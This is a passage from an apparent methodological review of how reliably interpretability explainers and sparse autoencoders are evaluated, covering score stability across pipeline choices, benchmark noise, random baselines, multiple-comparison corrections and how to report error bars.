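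Van der Ben and colleagues tested SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. Most experiments used about 250 features from a BatchTopK SAE. They varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the corpus (web text from the Pile or C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the draw (five random sets of ten texts from each feature's 100 most activating texts)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
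- the wording (the original description and three paraphrases).

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The table lists the ICCs for Pythia first and Apertus second. Under the convention used, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
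| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores are stable when only the wording changes, because the test texts stay the same, but they are unstable when the texts change. Changing the corpus also changes the texts, so if new texts from the same corpus already reorder the features, a low ICC between corpora doesn't show that the type of corpus matters.

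Some differences between corpora may also be real. One Pythia feature got the description "specific bacterial species" on the Pile and a description about computer viruses on code. Both descriptions had high simulation scores (0.87 and 0.79), and the feature may respond to infection in general.

Fuzzing scores are unstable no matter which factor is varied, but they averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance. If nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few lasting differences between features for an intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure.

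The instability matters most to researchers who use scores to choose individual features, for example to study by hand. For Pythia's simulation scores, the top-ten lists from two draws had on average about a third of a feature in common, slightly less than random lists would. The lists from two wordings of the same descriptions had about seven features in common. Top-ten lists based on detection scores are partly arbitrary, because those scores come in steps of 0.05 and many features tie.

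Reliability studies like this one can't detect an error that is the same in every condition. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found such an error in the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features. For a GPT-2 SAE, the non-activating texts had an average of 3.6 marked tokens and the activating texts 1.9. A simple rule that counts the marks, and is given the number in each non-activating text, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two types of text. Language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

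In a test on 500 new features, a rule without that extra knowledge still scored higher than the language models (90.2% versus 84.4%). A high fuzzing score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a description is good. Chen did not show that any published ranking is wrong, since the marks may help all descriptions about equally.

### A shift that all features share

Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative ICC for simulation as rankings that agree less than chance. Their average scores suggest another explanation.

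| Draw | Pythia, average simulation score | Apertus, average simulation score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

If each feature had its own independent draw, the average over Pythia's 239 features would vary by only about 0.02 from draw to draw. Its standard deviation was actually 0.24, and the averages for the two models rose and fell together, so something in each draw must have affected all the features in both models. One possible cause is a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 texts.

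This shift also explains much of the study's most striking example. A Pythia feature got almost the same description in all five draws, roughly "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Four of the five are within 0.09 of the average for all features in the same draw. Only the second is far from its draw's average, at 0.73 against 0.27.

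Removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation to only about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, as calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs. Even without the shift, the scores of single features change almost completely from one draw to the next in this experiment.

However, the experiment may be harsher than normal practice. With the ten most activating texts from the Pile, the same Pythia SAE had an average simulation score of 0.71, higher than in any of the five draws. When all the texts come from a wider pool, the correlation may be lower and noisier.

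### Do pipeline choices outweigh architecture?

The study's main claim is that pipeline choices cause more variance in scores than SAE architecture does. To measure the effect of architecture, van der Ben and colleagues also scored a standard and a Matryoshka SAE for each model. The table shows the percentage of variance they attribute to each source, again with Pythia first.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
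|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

(These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives some different ones, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of draws on Pythia's simulation scores.)

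Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares leave out the differences between features. They also seem to compare changes in the average score, for architecture, with changes in each feature's score, for the other choices. For architecture, we can only measure the change in the average because features in different SAEs can't be matched one to one.

We can check this for Pythia's simulation scores. If we add the variance within features for each of the four pipeline choices to the variance of the three architecture averages, the shares of the total are 41%, 46%, 5%, 5% and 2%, close to the published 38%, 50%, 4% or 5%, and 2%.

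Most of the variance within features does not matter when comparing two SAEs, because averaging over 250 features makes the variance from noise 250 times smaller if the noise is independent between features. It is therefore fairer to look only at averages. Pythia's average simulation score varied over a range of 0.65 between draws, 0.15 between architectures, 0.14 between corpora, 0.04 between wordings and 0.01 between explainers. Only the draw had a clearly larger effect than the architecture.

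The largest difference between architectures on Pythia was also much too large to be instance noise. On simulation, the standard SAE averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.221) and the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602 (standard deviation 0.435). Van der Ben and colleagues report a Cohen's d of −0.44, a small to medium effect. With about 250 features each, the difference of 0.154 has a standard error of 0.031, so it is about five standard errors from zero. The standard SAE almost certainly has the higher average for this corpus, draw, explainer and scorer.

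Adding features doesn't average out an error that they all share, so it can't show whether the result would hold with another pipeline. Suppose one paper scored Pythia's SAE on draw 3 and another scored Apertus's SAE on draw 5. Pythia would seem better by 0.65, but if the draws were swapped, Apertus would seem better by 0.58. When both SAEs have the same draw, the difference stays between −0.004 and 0.068. Pairing by draw removes nearly all of the shared shift here, just as pairing by photograph removed differences in difficulty. The study's warning therefore applies much more to comparisons between papers than to comparisons within one controlled study.

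Controlling the pipeline can be harder than it looks. Four of the experiments included a condition that used the same BatchTopK SAE, the Pile, and Gemini Flash as the explainer, so the averages for that condition should differ only by instance noise and run noise.

| Experiment containing this condition | Pythia, simulation | Apertus, simulation | Apertus, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.705 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
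| Explainer | 0.740 | 0.672 | 0.617 |
| Wording | 0.670 | 0.492 | 0.703 |
| Architecture | 0.682 | 0.508 | 0.700 |

For Apertus, the average simulation score is 0.18 higher in the explainer experiment than in the wording experiment, a gap of nearly six standard errors. Some unrecorded difference between the experiments must have caused most of this gap. That difference might be the minimum number of activating texts required per feature, since requiring ten instead of one removes about half of the features.

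This undermines the architecture comparison on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues call all the differences there small, but the published detection averages, 0.700 for BatchTopK and 0.619 for Matryoshka, imply a Cohen's d of about 0.7. Yet BatchTopK scored 0.617 in the explainer experiment, so the pipeline alone could explain the apparent effect of architecture. These accidental repeats support the study's main claim better than its variance shares do.

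### Can SAEBench tell similar SAEs apart?

SAE developers usually compare scores averaged over many features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the SAEBench scores used for these comparisons. One score measures automated interpretability, and most of the others test how well features match known concepts. Sparse probing trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from a few features. The sae-probes version uses 113 datasets instead of 5. TPP and SCR switch off selected features and measure the effect on classifiers. RAVEL tests whether changing features can alter one fact about something without altering others.

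The audit first measured run noise by scoring a single SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B five times with different seeds.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation over five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

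The last column gives the threshold that the difference between two SAEs' scores must exceed to be significant at the 5% level when each SAE is scored once. The threshold is 2.78 × √2 standard deviations, where 2.78 is the Student's t factor for five runs. Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers it. Chanin puts the threshold at about 1.6 standard deviations for three runs and 1.0 for five, but the formula in the paper gives 2.3 and 1.5.

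The automated interpretability score varies little between runs because each run averages 1,000 randomly chosen features. The standard deviation of this average was 0.004, and it fell to 0.002 when every run used the same 1,000 features. A value of 0.004 for the average corresponds to about 0.13 for a single feature, so comparing two features would still be very noisy. SAEBench also samples texts separately for each feature, which may be why its averages don't show the large shared shifts that van der Ben and colleagues found.

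A score with low run noise may still fail to identify the better training method, because retraining the same kind of SAE gives a different SAE. This is a second kind of model noise, from retraining the SAE rather than the language model. To measure it, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many shorter portions of the feature list they were trained to reconstruct activations from at each step. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and scored every run at nine points during training, which gave 108 scores for each of 34 metrics.

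Chanin divided each metric's variance into parts for the variant, the training seed and the point in training. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in seven metrics, which would happen less than once in 1,000 times if all 108 scores were independent noise. Three of the seven measure how accurately the SAE rebuilds x, and one is the share of features that ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's "disentangle" score. The variant accounted for less than 20% of the variance in the remaining 27 metrics, including 16% in automated interpretability.

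But the 108 scores aren't independent, because each training run produced nine of them. A better test treats the 12 runs as the sample. If the variants were equally good, the variance of their averages would be about a third of the variance between runs of the same variant, because each average covers three runs. The next table applies this test to the published shares.

| Metric | Share from variant | Share from seed | Variant share relative to what chance predicts | p-value |
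|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 27% | 8% | 10 times | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 25% | 26% | 2.9 times | 0.10 |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 4.4 times | 0.04 |
| SCR, 20 features | 15% | 68% | 0.7 times | above 0.5 |

The result for sae-probes remains valid, but RAVEL no longer separates the variants clearly. Its rankings of the variants also agreed poorly between seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Automated interpretability does somewhat better than you would expect from its 16%. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, although a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when there are 34 metrics.

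Nine of the 34 metrics picked a different best variant with each of the three seeds. Anyone who trained each variant once and used one of these metrics would have chosen a winner largely by luck. Chanin points out that this doesn't prove a metric is bad, because three random picks from four variants are all different 38% of the time. If every metric had picked at random, we would expect about 13 to pick three different winners and about two to pick the same winner three times. The actual counts were nine and nine. The metrics overlap, so these counts are not a formal test, but they suggest that the scores as a group are better than random.

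Four variants are too few to say much about how well a metric ranks SAEs, since two random rankings of four agree completely one time in 24. The variants may also be almost equally good at what some of the metrics measure, in which case a good metric should not separate them. Chanin also compared four SAEs that differed much more, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka. The metrics agreed better on these, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.08, though each SAE had only one training run.

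Consistency between seeds isn't enough to make a metric reliable either. With 500 features switched off, TPP ranked the four variants very consistently (an average correlation of 0.87), but its scores got worse as training went on. On artificial data with known features, SCR scores with 500 features had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAE had recovered the known features, so worse SAEs tended to score higher. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

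### When there are only six tasks

Some explainers now run their own experiments, and their benchmarks have very few instances. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. It receives the components of a known circuit and runs experiments on each one to describe its role. Claude then groups components with similar roles. Another language model, GPT-5, compares the descriptions with those that human researchers published.

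The comparison used six tasks from earlier papers, including IOI in two models and Greater-Than. For each task, Haklay and colleagues ran the analysis three times and repeated the grouping five times for each run. They found that the agent did about as well as a simpler system, in which Claude receives a fixed set of experimental results and writes its descriptions in one pass.

The 15 groupings per task reduce run noise, but the sample size is still six for a claim about circuit analysis in general. The circuits have 143 components, 64 of them in one task, but components of the same circuit are not independent because they share a model, a set of prompts and one team's published interpretation. With six tasks, a sign test is significant only if the same system wins all six (p = 0.03), since five wins give p = 0.22. A paired t-test would have 80% power only if the average difference were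 at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a useful advantage for the agent.

Haklay and colleagues also scored the groupings without the human answers. They swapped the weights of pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and measured how much the model's output changed. Heads with the same role should be nearly interchangeable. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is high if the heads in a group are more interchangeable with each other than with heads in other groups.

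| Task | Agent, average | One-pass system, average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| IOI, Pythia | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The average difference is 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.10. The agent did better on both IOI tasks and slightly worse on the other three, so either system could have scored higher on a benchmark with a different mix of tasks.

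Scores varied widely between runs. On acronyms, both systems averaged about zero, but the best run of each scored 0.30. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score to choose the best of several runs. That is reasonable, but choosing the best run tends to inflate its score (the winner's curse).

With so few tasks, one faulty answer key can also change the result. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia's IOI circuit as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head correctly could therefore receive a lower score.

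Claude could also list the heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit and their roles from memory. To test whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy on IOI fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The agent therefore used the evidence to some extent, but its score on this task may still be too high. More runs wouldn't correct this, because every run uses a model that has already learned the published answer.

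## Whether explainers beat random explanations

A faithfulness score means little until we know what a random explanation would score, because removing almost any part of an input changes a model's output. In one example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), the explanation picks out steps in the written reasoning of a large Llama model answering commonsense questions. The selected steps beat randomly chosen ones only 19% of the time, even though removing them gave an apparently excellent comprehensiveness score of 0.95.

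### A randomisation test by hand

Suppose a classifier gives a 20-word film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explainer marks four words as the most important. The probability is 0.82 with only those four words and 0.50 with no words. Basu and Chakraborty score the explanation by dividing the increase from the four words by the increase from the full review, which gives (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.80.

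We then draw 19 random sets of four words from the same review and score them the same way. Suppose their scores are −0.03, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.16, 0.19, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.82. The explanation beats 18 of the 19, a win rate of 95%.

To get a p-value, we imagine that the explanation is itself a random set. All 20 sets are then on an equal footing, and the chance that the explanation ranks first or second is 2/20 = 0.10. In general, with M random sets,

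p = (1 + number of random sets that score at least as high) / (M + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so a test with fewer than 19 random sets can never reach 0.05.

Short texts also limit how often an explanation can beat random ones, because some of the random ones are likely to be identical to it. Basu and Chakraborty give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the explanation. It beats 46 of 50 random pairs of words, which they call strong faithfulness, but by their formula p is 5/51, or 0.098. If each word is one token, the phrase has only ten possible pairs, so about five of the 50 random pairs will be the explanation itself. These count as ties, not wins, so even the best possible pair would win only about 90% of the time.

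With a single random set, the p-value can't be below 0.5. The size of the explanation's lead is also very uncertain. In the 20-word review, the explanation could be ahead by 0.83 or behind by 0.02, depending on the random draw.

This noise also affects averages over many reviews. The random scores above have a standard deviation of 0.21. Suppose the explainer's lead over the average random set varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.20. With one random set per review, the measured lead has a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.21²) = 0.29. With 50 sets it is 0.20, so using one set instead of 50 doubles the number of reviews needed for the same precision. As with reruns of an explainer, the same computing time improves the average more when spent on extra reviews, but judging whether the explainer beats random on a single review always requires many sets.

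### Five hundred texts and fifty random sets

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets, using 500 texts from each dataset. They compared an explainer based on the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, with one based on gradients. Each explanation consisted of the 20% of tokens that the explainer ranked highest, and they compared it with 50 random sets of the same size.

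They removed the remaining tokens in two ways. Deletion cuts the tokens out, and retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts. The result sometimes depended on the removal method. With Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill. For attention, five of the 28 model-dataset combinations crossed the 55% line between "near-random" and "weakly faithful" when the removal method changed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise argues that deletion and insertion rankings of image explainers depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

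Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explainer had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call "anti-faithful". Most of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the most importance to function words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

But a random explanation would average 50%, so an explainer that picked words at random would be labeled "anti-faithful" about half the time. A random explanation is equally likely to take any rank among the random sets, so its win rates on single texts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. The average over 500 texts then has a standard error of 1.3 points, so 95% of such averages would fall between 47.4% and 52.6% by chance.

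By this standard, 34 of the 56 win rates are above chance, 12 are below it, and 10 are too close to call. Eleven of the 12 would remain below chance after a Bonferroni correction for 56 tests. So some explainers really do worse than random selection by this measure, although fewer than 18. (Ties lower the chance level on very short texts. If the explanation is one token out of five, a random choice wins only 40% of the time.)

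Fifty random sets per text are plenty for these averages, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of texts. The 200 bootstrap resamples used to compute the confidence intervals are also adequate, though more would make the endpoints more stable.

The 500 texts are too few to distinguish scores that are close together. The "near-random" (50% to 55%) and "weakly faithful" (55% to 60%) categories are each 5 points wide, about the same as the 95% range for a random explanation. On short film reviews, attention scored 62.2% with DeepSeek and 60.6% with GPT-2. If the two models' win rates are uncorrelated across texts, detecting a true difference of 1.6 points would take about 5,300 texts.

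Basu and Chakraborty report confidence intervals for only five results, ranging from ±1.8 to ±5.5 points. The widest is for an average win rate of 34.2%. Win rates with that average have a standard deviation of at most 47 points, so 500 texts would give an interval no wider than ±4.2. The ±5.5 interval therefore probably comes from fewer than 500 texts.

Other choices affect win rates more than the sampling of texts does. On the short reviews, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings of the prompt. On French reviews, it was 15.8% in the main comparison (interval 11.2% to 20.4%), but 49.0% for what appears to be the same setting in a table on the effect of keeping more or fewer tokens. One of the most extreme "anti-faithful" results therefore depends on something missing from the published settings.

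### Two small p-values out of more than thirty

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can find the sparse autoencoder features that influence GPT-2 small's response to film reviews. They trained classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the features, and used SHAP and other explainers to score each feature's importance to the classifier. They then switched off or boosted single features inside GPT-2, and measured the change in how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

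The attributions should correlate with these changes if they are faithful to GPT-2. A random ranking has an expected correlation of zero, so this test needs no random draws. (A low correlation could also mean that the classifier and GPT-2 rely on different features, in which case SHAP might still describe the classifier correctly.)

The uncorrected results contain more than 30 tests, mostly on random samples of 20 features, and two have p-values below 0.05. If there were no real correlations, 30 tests would produce an average of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 such results. They would produce two or more about 45% of the time if the tests were independent. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that two is about what chance alone would produce.

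However, the count does not reflect how small the p-values are. One published test, on 20 features chosen for their large positive SHAP values, gave a p-value of 0.0001, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran the tests on all 116 features that passed their filters. The table shows the seven tests for one classifier, a small neural network. "Size" correlations ignore signs, and "direction" correlations include them. The p-values follow from the published correlations, and the last two columns give the thresholds for two common corrections at the 5% level.

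| Test | Correlation | Uncorrected p | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, size | 0.279 | 0.0024 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Integrated Gradients, size | 0.278 | 0.0025 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| Gradient × Input, size | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| SHAP, direction | −0.157 | 0.092 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| Integrated Gradients, direction | −0.046 | 0.62 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
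| Gradient × Input, direction | −0.031 | 0.74 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| Classifier weights, size | −0.011 | 0.91 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, accepting results until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, then accepts the result with the largest p-value that passes and all results with smaller p-values.

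Three of the seven tests are significant without a correction. After either the Holm or the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the first two remain significant and Gradient × Input does not. At a 10% level, which doubles every threshold, Gradient × Input (p = 0.034) would be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg (threshold 0.043) but not under Holm (threshold 0.020).

Tests of different explainers can duplicate one another. For the other classifier, which is linear, four of eight tests remained significant after correction, but three of those four are the same result, because SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input give identical values for a linear model.

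A correction can also hide a real effect when the p-values are coarse. Basu and Chakraborty tested four explainers on BERT, an older language model, using five datasets and 100 random sets per text. In 17 of the 20 combinations, no text had a significant result after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at the 10% level. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction covered all 500 texts, a text with that p-value counts as significant only if at least 50 texts have it, so the share of significant texts must be either zero or at least about 10%. The other three combinations had shares of 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4%. An explainer could then beat all 100 random sets on 45 texts, about nine times as many as expected by chance, and still be listed at 0%.

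### Choosing what counts as random

A circuit can be compared with random circuits in the same way. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a circuit is more faithful than at least a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%. The null hypothesis is that the share is smaller. With a 90% threshold, a circuit that beats all n random circuits drawn has a p-value of 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at n = 29.

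*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used this test with a threshold of 80% and repeated the random sampling ten times. If each repetition drew one circuit, even ten wins out of ten would give a p-value of 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11.

Beating random circuits is much harder when they are larger than the circuit being tested. The same paper's circuit for indirect object identification, with 0.4% of the model's nodes, met the 80% standard against random circuits with up to about 60% of the nodes. But even a circuit that easily beats random ones may be a poor copy of the model. Shi and colleagues found that published circuits were far from random, yet the ones for indirect object identification and Greater-Than failed all three stricter tests, including one for matching the full model's performance.

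### Finding structure in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

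For example, the paper passes 300 film-review sentences through a BERT network with random weights and correlates many summaries of its internal activity with the sentiment labels. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05. These are easy to deal with, because a correction for multiple tests should remove them.

The paper's harder case is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on much of the information in its input words, and the probe can use it.

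The random baseline here is a random network, not a random explanation. A probe that beats random guessing shows that the information is present, but it must also beat random networks to show that training made the information easier to read. Among other probes, those for parts of speech did beat random networks in BERT's middle layers, and those for the locations of places did so in the last layers of a small Pythia model.

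The number of random networks also limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which they fixed part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values and trained the rest. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The interpretability scores come from a single run, so the small gap between them has no error bar.

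One of these baselines is only partly random, because its feature directions can move during training as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional layer typically have about 0.02. This baseline nearly matches a trained autoencoder, so a score near 0.9 is weak evidence that the trained autoencoder's features are the model's own. But because the baseline's directions can also be partly learned, the near match doesn't show that the trained autoencoder learned nothing.

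### Losing to an edge detector

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that tests explainers on images with known correct explanations. In one set of tasks, the network has to tell a T-shaped Tetris block from an L-shaped one against a noisy background, and the correct explanation is the blocks' pixels. The paper also reports that, in earlier benchmarks, popular explainers often struggle to beat random baselines and can do worse than simple edge detectors. Tomsett and colleagues used an edge detector as a baseline for the same reason.

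The platform's precision score is the same as relevance rank accuracy, the share of the top-ranked pixels that are correct. The score that random pixels would get depends on how much of the image is correct, so it varies with the task. Two 256-pixel blocks together fill an eighth of a 64 × 64 image, so random pixels would have a precision of about 12.5%. With a single thinner block of 64 pixels, they would have a precision of about 1.6%. Smoothing the edges raises both figures somewhat. A precision of 15% would be close to chance in the first task and far above it in the second.

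Clark and colleagues trace many of the errors to suppressor variables, which carry no information about the answer but help the model remove noise from inputs that do. For example, a background pixel may indicate how bright the whole picture is. An explainer that highlights this pixel gets a lower score even if the network really uses it, much as in the artificial data that Agarwal and colleagues criticised. Failing to beat random pixels on such a benchmark therefore shows that the explainer is a poor guide to which pixels distinguish the classes, but it doesn't show that the explainer misdescribes the network.

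### A low bar that a small test can still miss

An explainer that beats random explanations has picked up some signal, and a few instances can be enough to show this. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compared attribution order with random order on 30 sales series and found a clear advantage for attribution order in both deletion and insertion. A test on 30 series has 80% power to detect an average advantage of about half a standard deviation.

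A test that can tell explainers from random explanations may still be unable to rank two good explainers. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness by a rank correlation that is about zero for random attributions. On wine quality data, SHAP averaged 0.290 and LIME 0.313, so both clearly beat chance. But SHAP's score varied from 0.20 to 0.35 across equally good models, much more than the gap between the two explainers.

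Win rates are especially poor for ranking explainers because they can't exceed 100%. If explainer A scores 0.80 on a text, explainer B scores 0.60 and the best of 50 random sets scores 0.55, both explainers have a win rate of 100%. Measuring the size of each explainer's lead over the random sets avoids this problem, but when B's lead is subtracted from A's, the random sets' score cancels out and leaves the ordinary paired difference between A and B.

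A failure to beat chance may only mean that the test was too small. With all 116 features, Xie and Al-Moubayed found a correlation of about 0.28 between SHAP's scores and the size of the effects. If that is the true value, a test on 20 features would detect it only about 22% of the time. The next table gives the number of texts needed for an 80% chance of detecting that an average win rate differs from 50%, assuming that win rates vary between texts as much as they do for random explanations.

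| True average win rate | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 1,700 |
| 55% | 270 |
| 60% | 68 |
| 70% | 17 |

An explainer with a win rate of 55% could beat every random set on one text in ten and do no better than chance on the rest, rather than being slightly useful on every text. A test with 50 texts would fail to detect such an explainer's advantage nearly four times out of five. If the explainer averaged 52% on those texts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 60%, which includes win rates that are worse than random and win rates that are clearly better.

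## How to report the spread and decide whether a difference is real

A tie and an inconclusive comparison can look the same in a results table, because both show two similar averages. To tell them apart, readers need to know how many instances, runs and trained models each average includes, and how much the paired differences varied.

### What a results table should contain

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for student researchers, advises reducing each independent run to one number before computing any statistics, because repeated measurements of one unit do not enlarge the sample.

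For an explainer benchmark, the table and its caption should give:

- the number of instances after any filters, and the number of independent groups they come from
- the number of runs per instance, and whether different instances shared random draws
- the number of trained models, and whether all of them received the same instances
- the meaning of each error bar (standard deviation, standard error or 95% interval) and what varied
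- the average paired difference, with its interval, for every comparison that the paper draws a conclusion from.

The individual scores belong in a separate file, with one row for each explainer, instance, run and trained model. Three explainers on 100 instances and three models, with one run each, need only 900 rows. With this file, readers can group the instances differently or apply another test. The software library *evalci* (2026), which compares language models, works from such a table because two averages are not enough to calculate the spread of paired differences.

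Krishnamachari also recommends choosing one primary metric before seeing the results, and reporting the conditions in which a new method does not help. Otherwise, a researcher who computes deletion and insertion scores with several masking values can highlight whichever score favours the new explainer.

### Four meanings of ± 0.02

Suppose a paper reports a score of 0.62 ± 0.02 from 100 instances and five runs of the explainer. The width of the 95% interval depends on what the 0.02 stands for.

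| Meaning of ± 0.02 | 95% interval for the average | Noise covered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over the five runs | ± 0.025 | Run noise only |
| Standard error over instances | ± 0.040 | Instance noise |
| 95% interval over instances | ± 0.020 | Instance noise |
| Standard deviation over instances | ± 0.004 | Instance noise |

In the top row, the standard error is 0.02/√5 = 0.009, and the Student's t factor for five runs is 2.78. The interval calculated from them covers the variation from rerunning the explainer on the same 100 instances. If the scores of single instances have a standard deviation of 0.25, the choice of instances adds a standard error of 0.025, which is nearly three times the standard error from reruns and is not included in the error bar.

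### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a way of testing language models, advises researchers to declare a difference only when the two models' intervals do not overlap. With 95% intervals, this rule is much stricter than a test at the 5% level. Two such intervals of equal width just touch when the averages are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. If the two averages are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each average, so the gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference and the p-value is 0.006. If the scores are paired with a correlation of 0.6, the p-value is about 0.00001.

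In the earlier example, explainer A had a true advantage of 0.03. With 440 photographs, the chance of detecting it was 80% using the paired interval and about 6% using the overlap rule.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Many papers plot bars of one standard error either side of the average. Two of these bars just touch when the averages are two standard errors apart, which for independent averages gives a p-value of 0.16. A visible gap between these bars may therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. Reporting the interval for the paired difference avoids both mistakes.

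### Resampling whole groups of instances

The ordinary bootstrap resamples individual scores, which makes confidence intervals too narrow if scores within the same group are related. A clustered bootstrap resamples whole groups instead.

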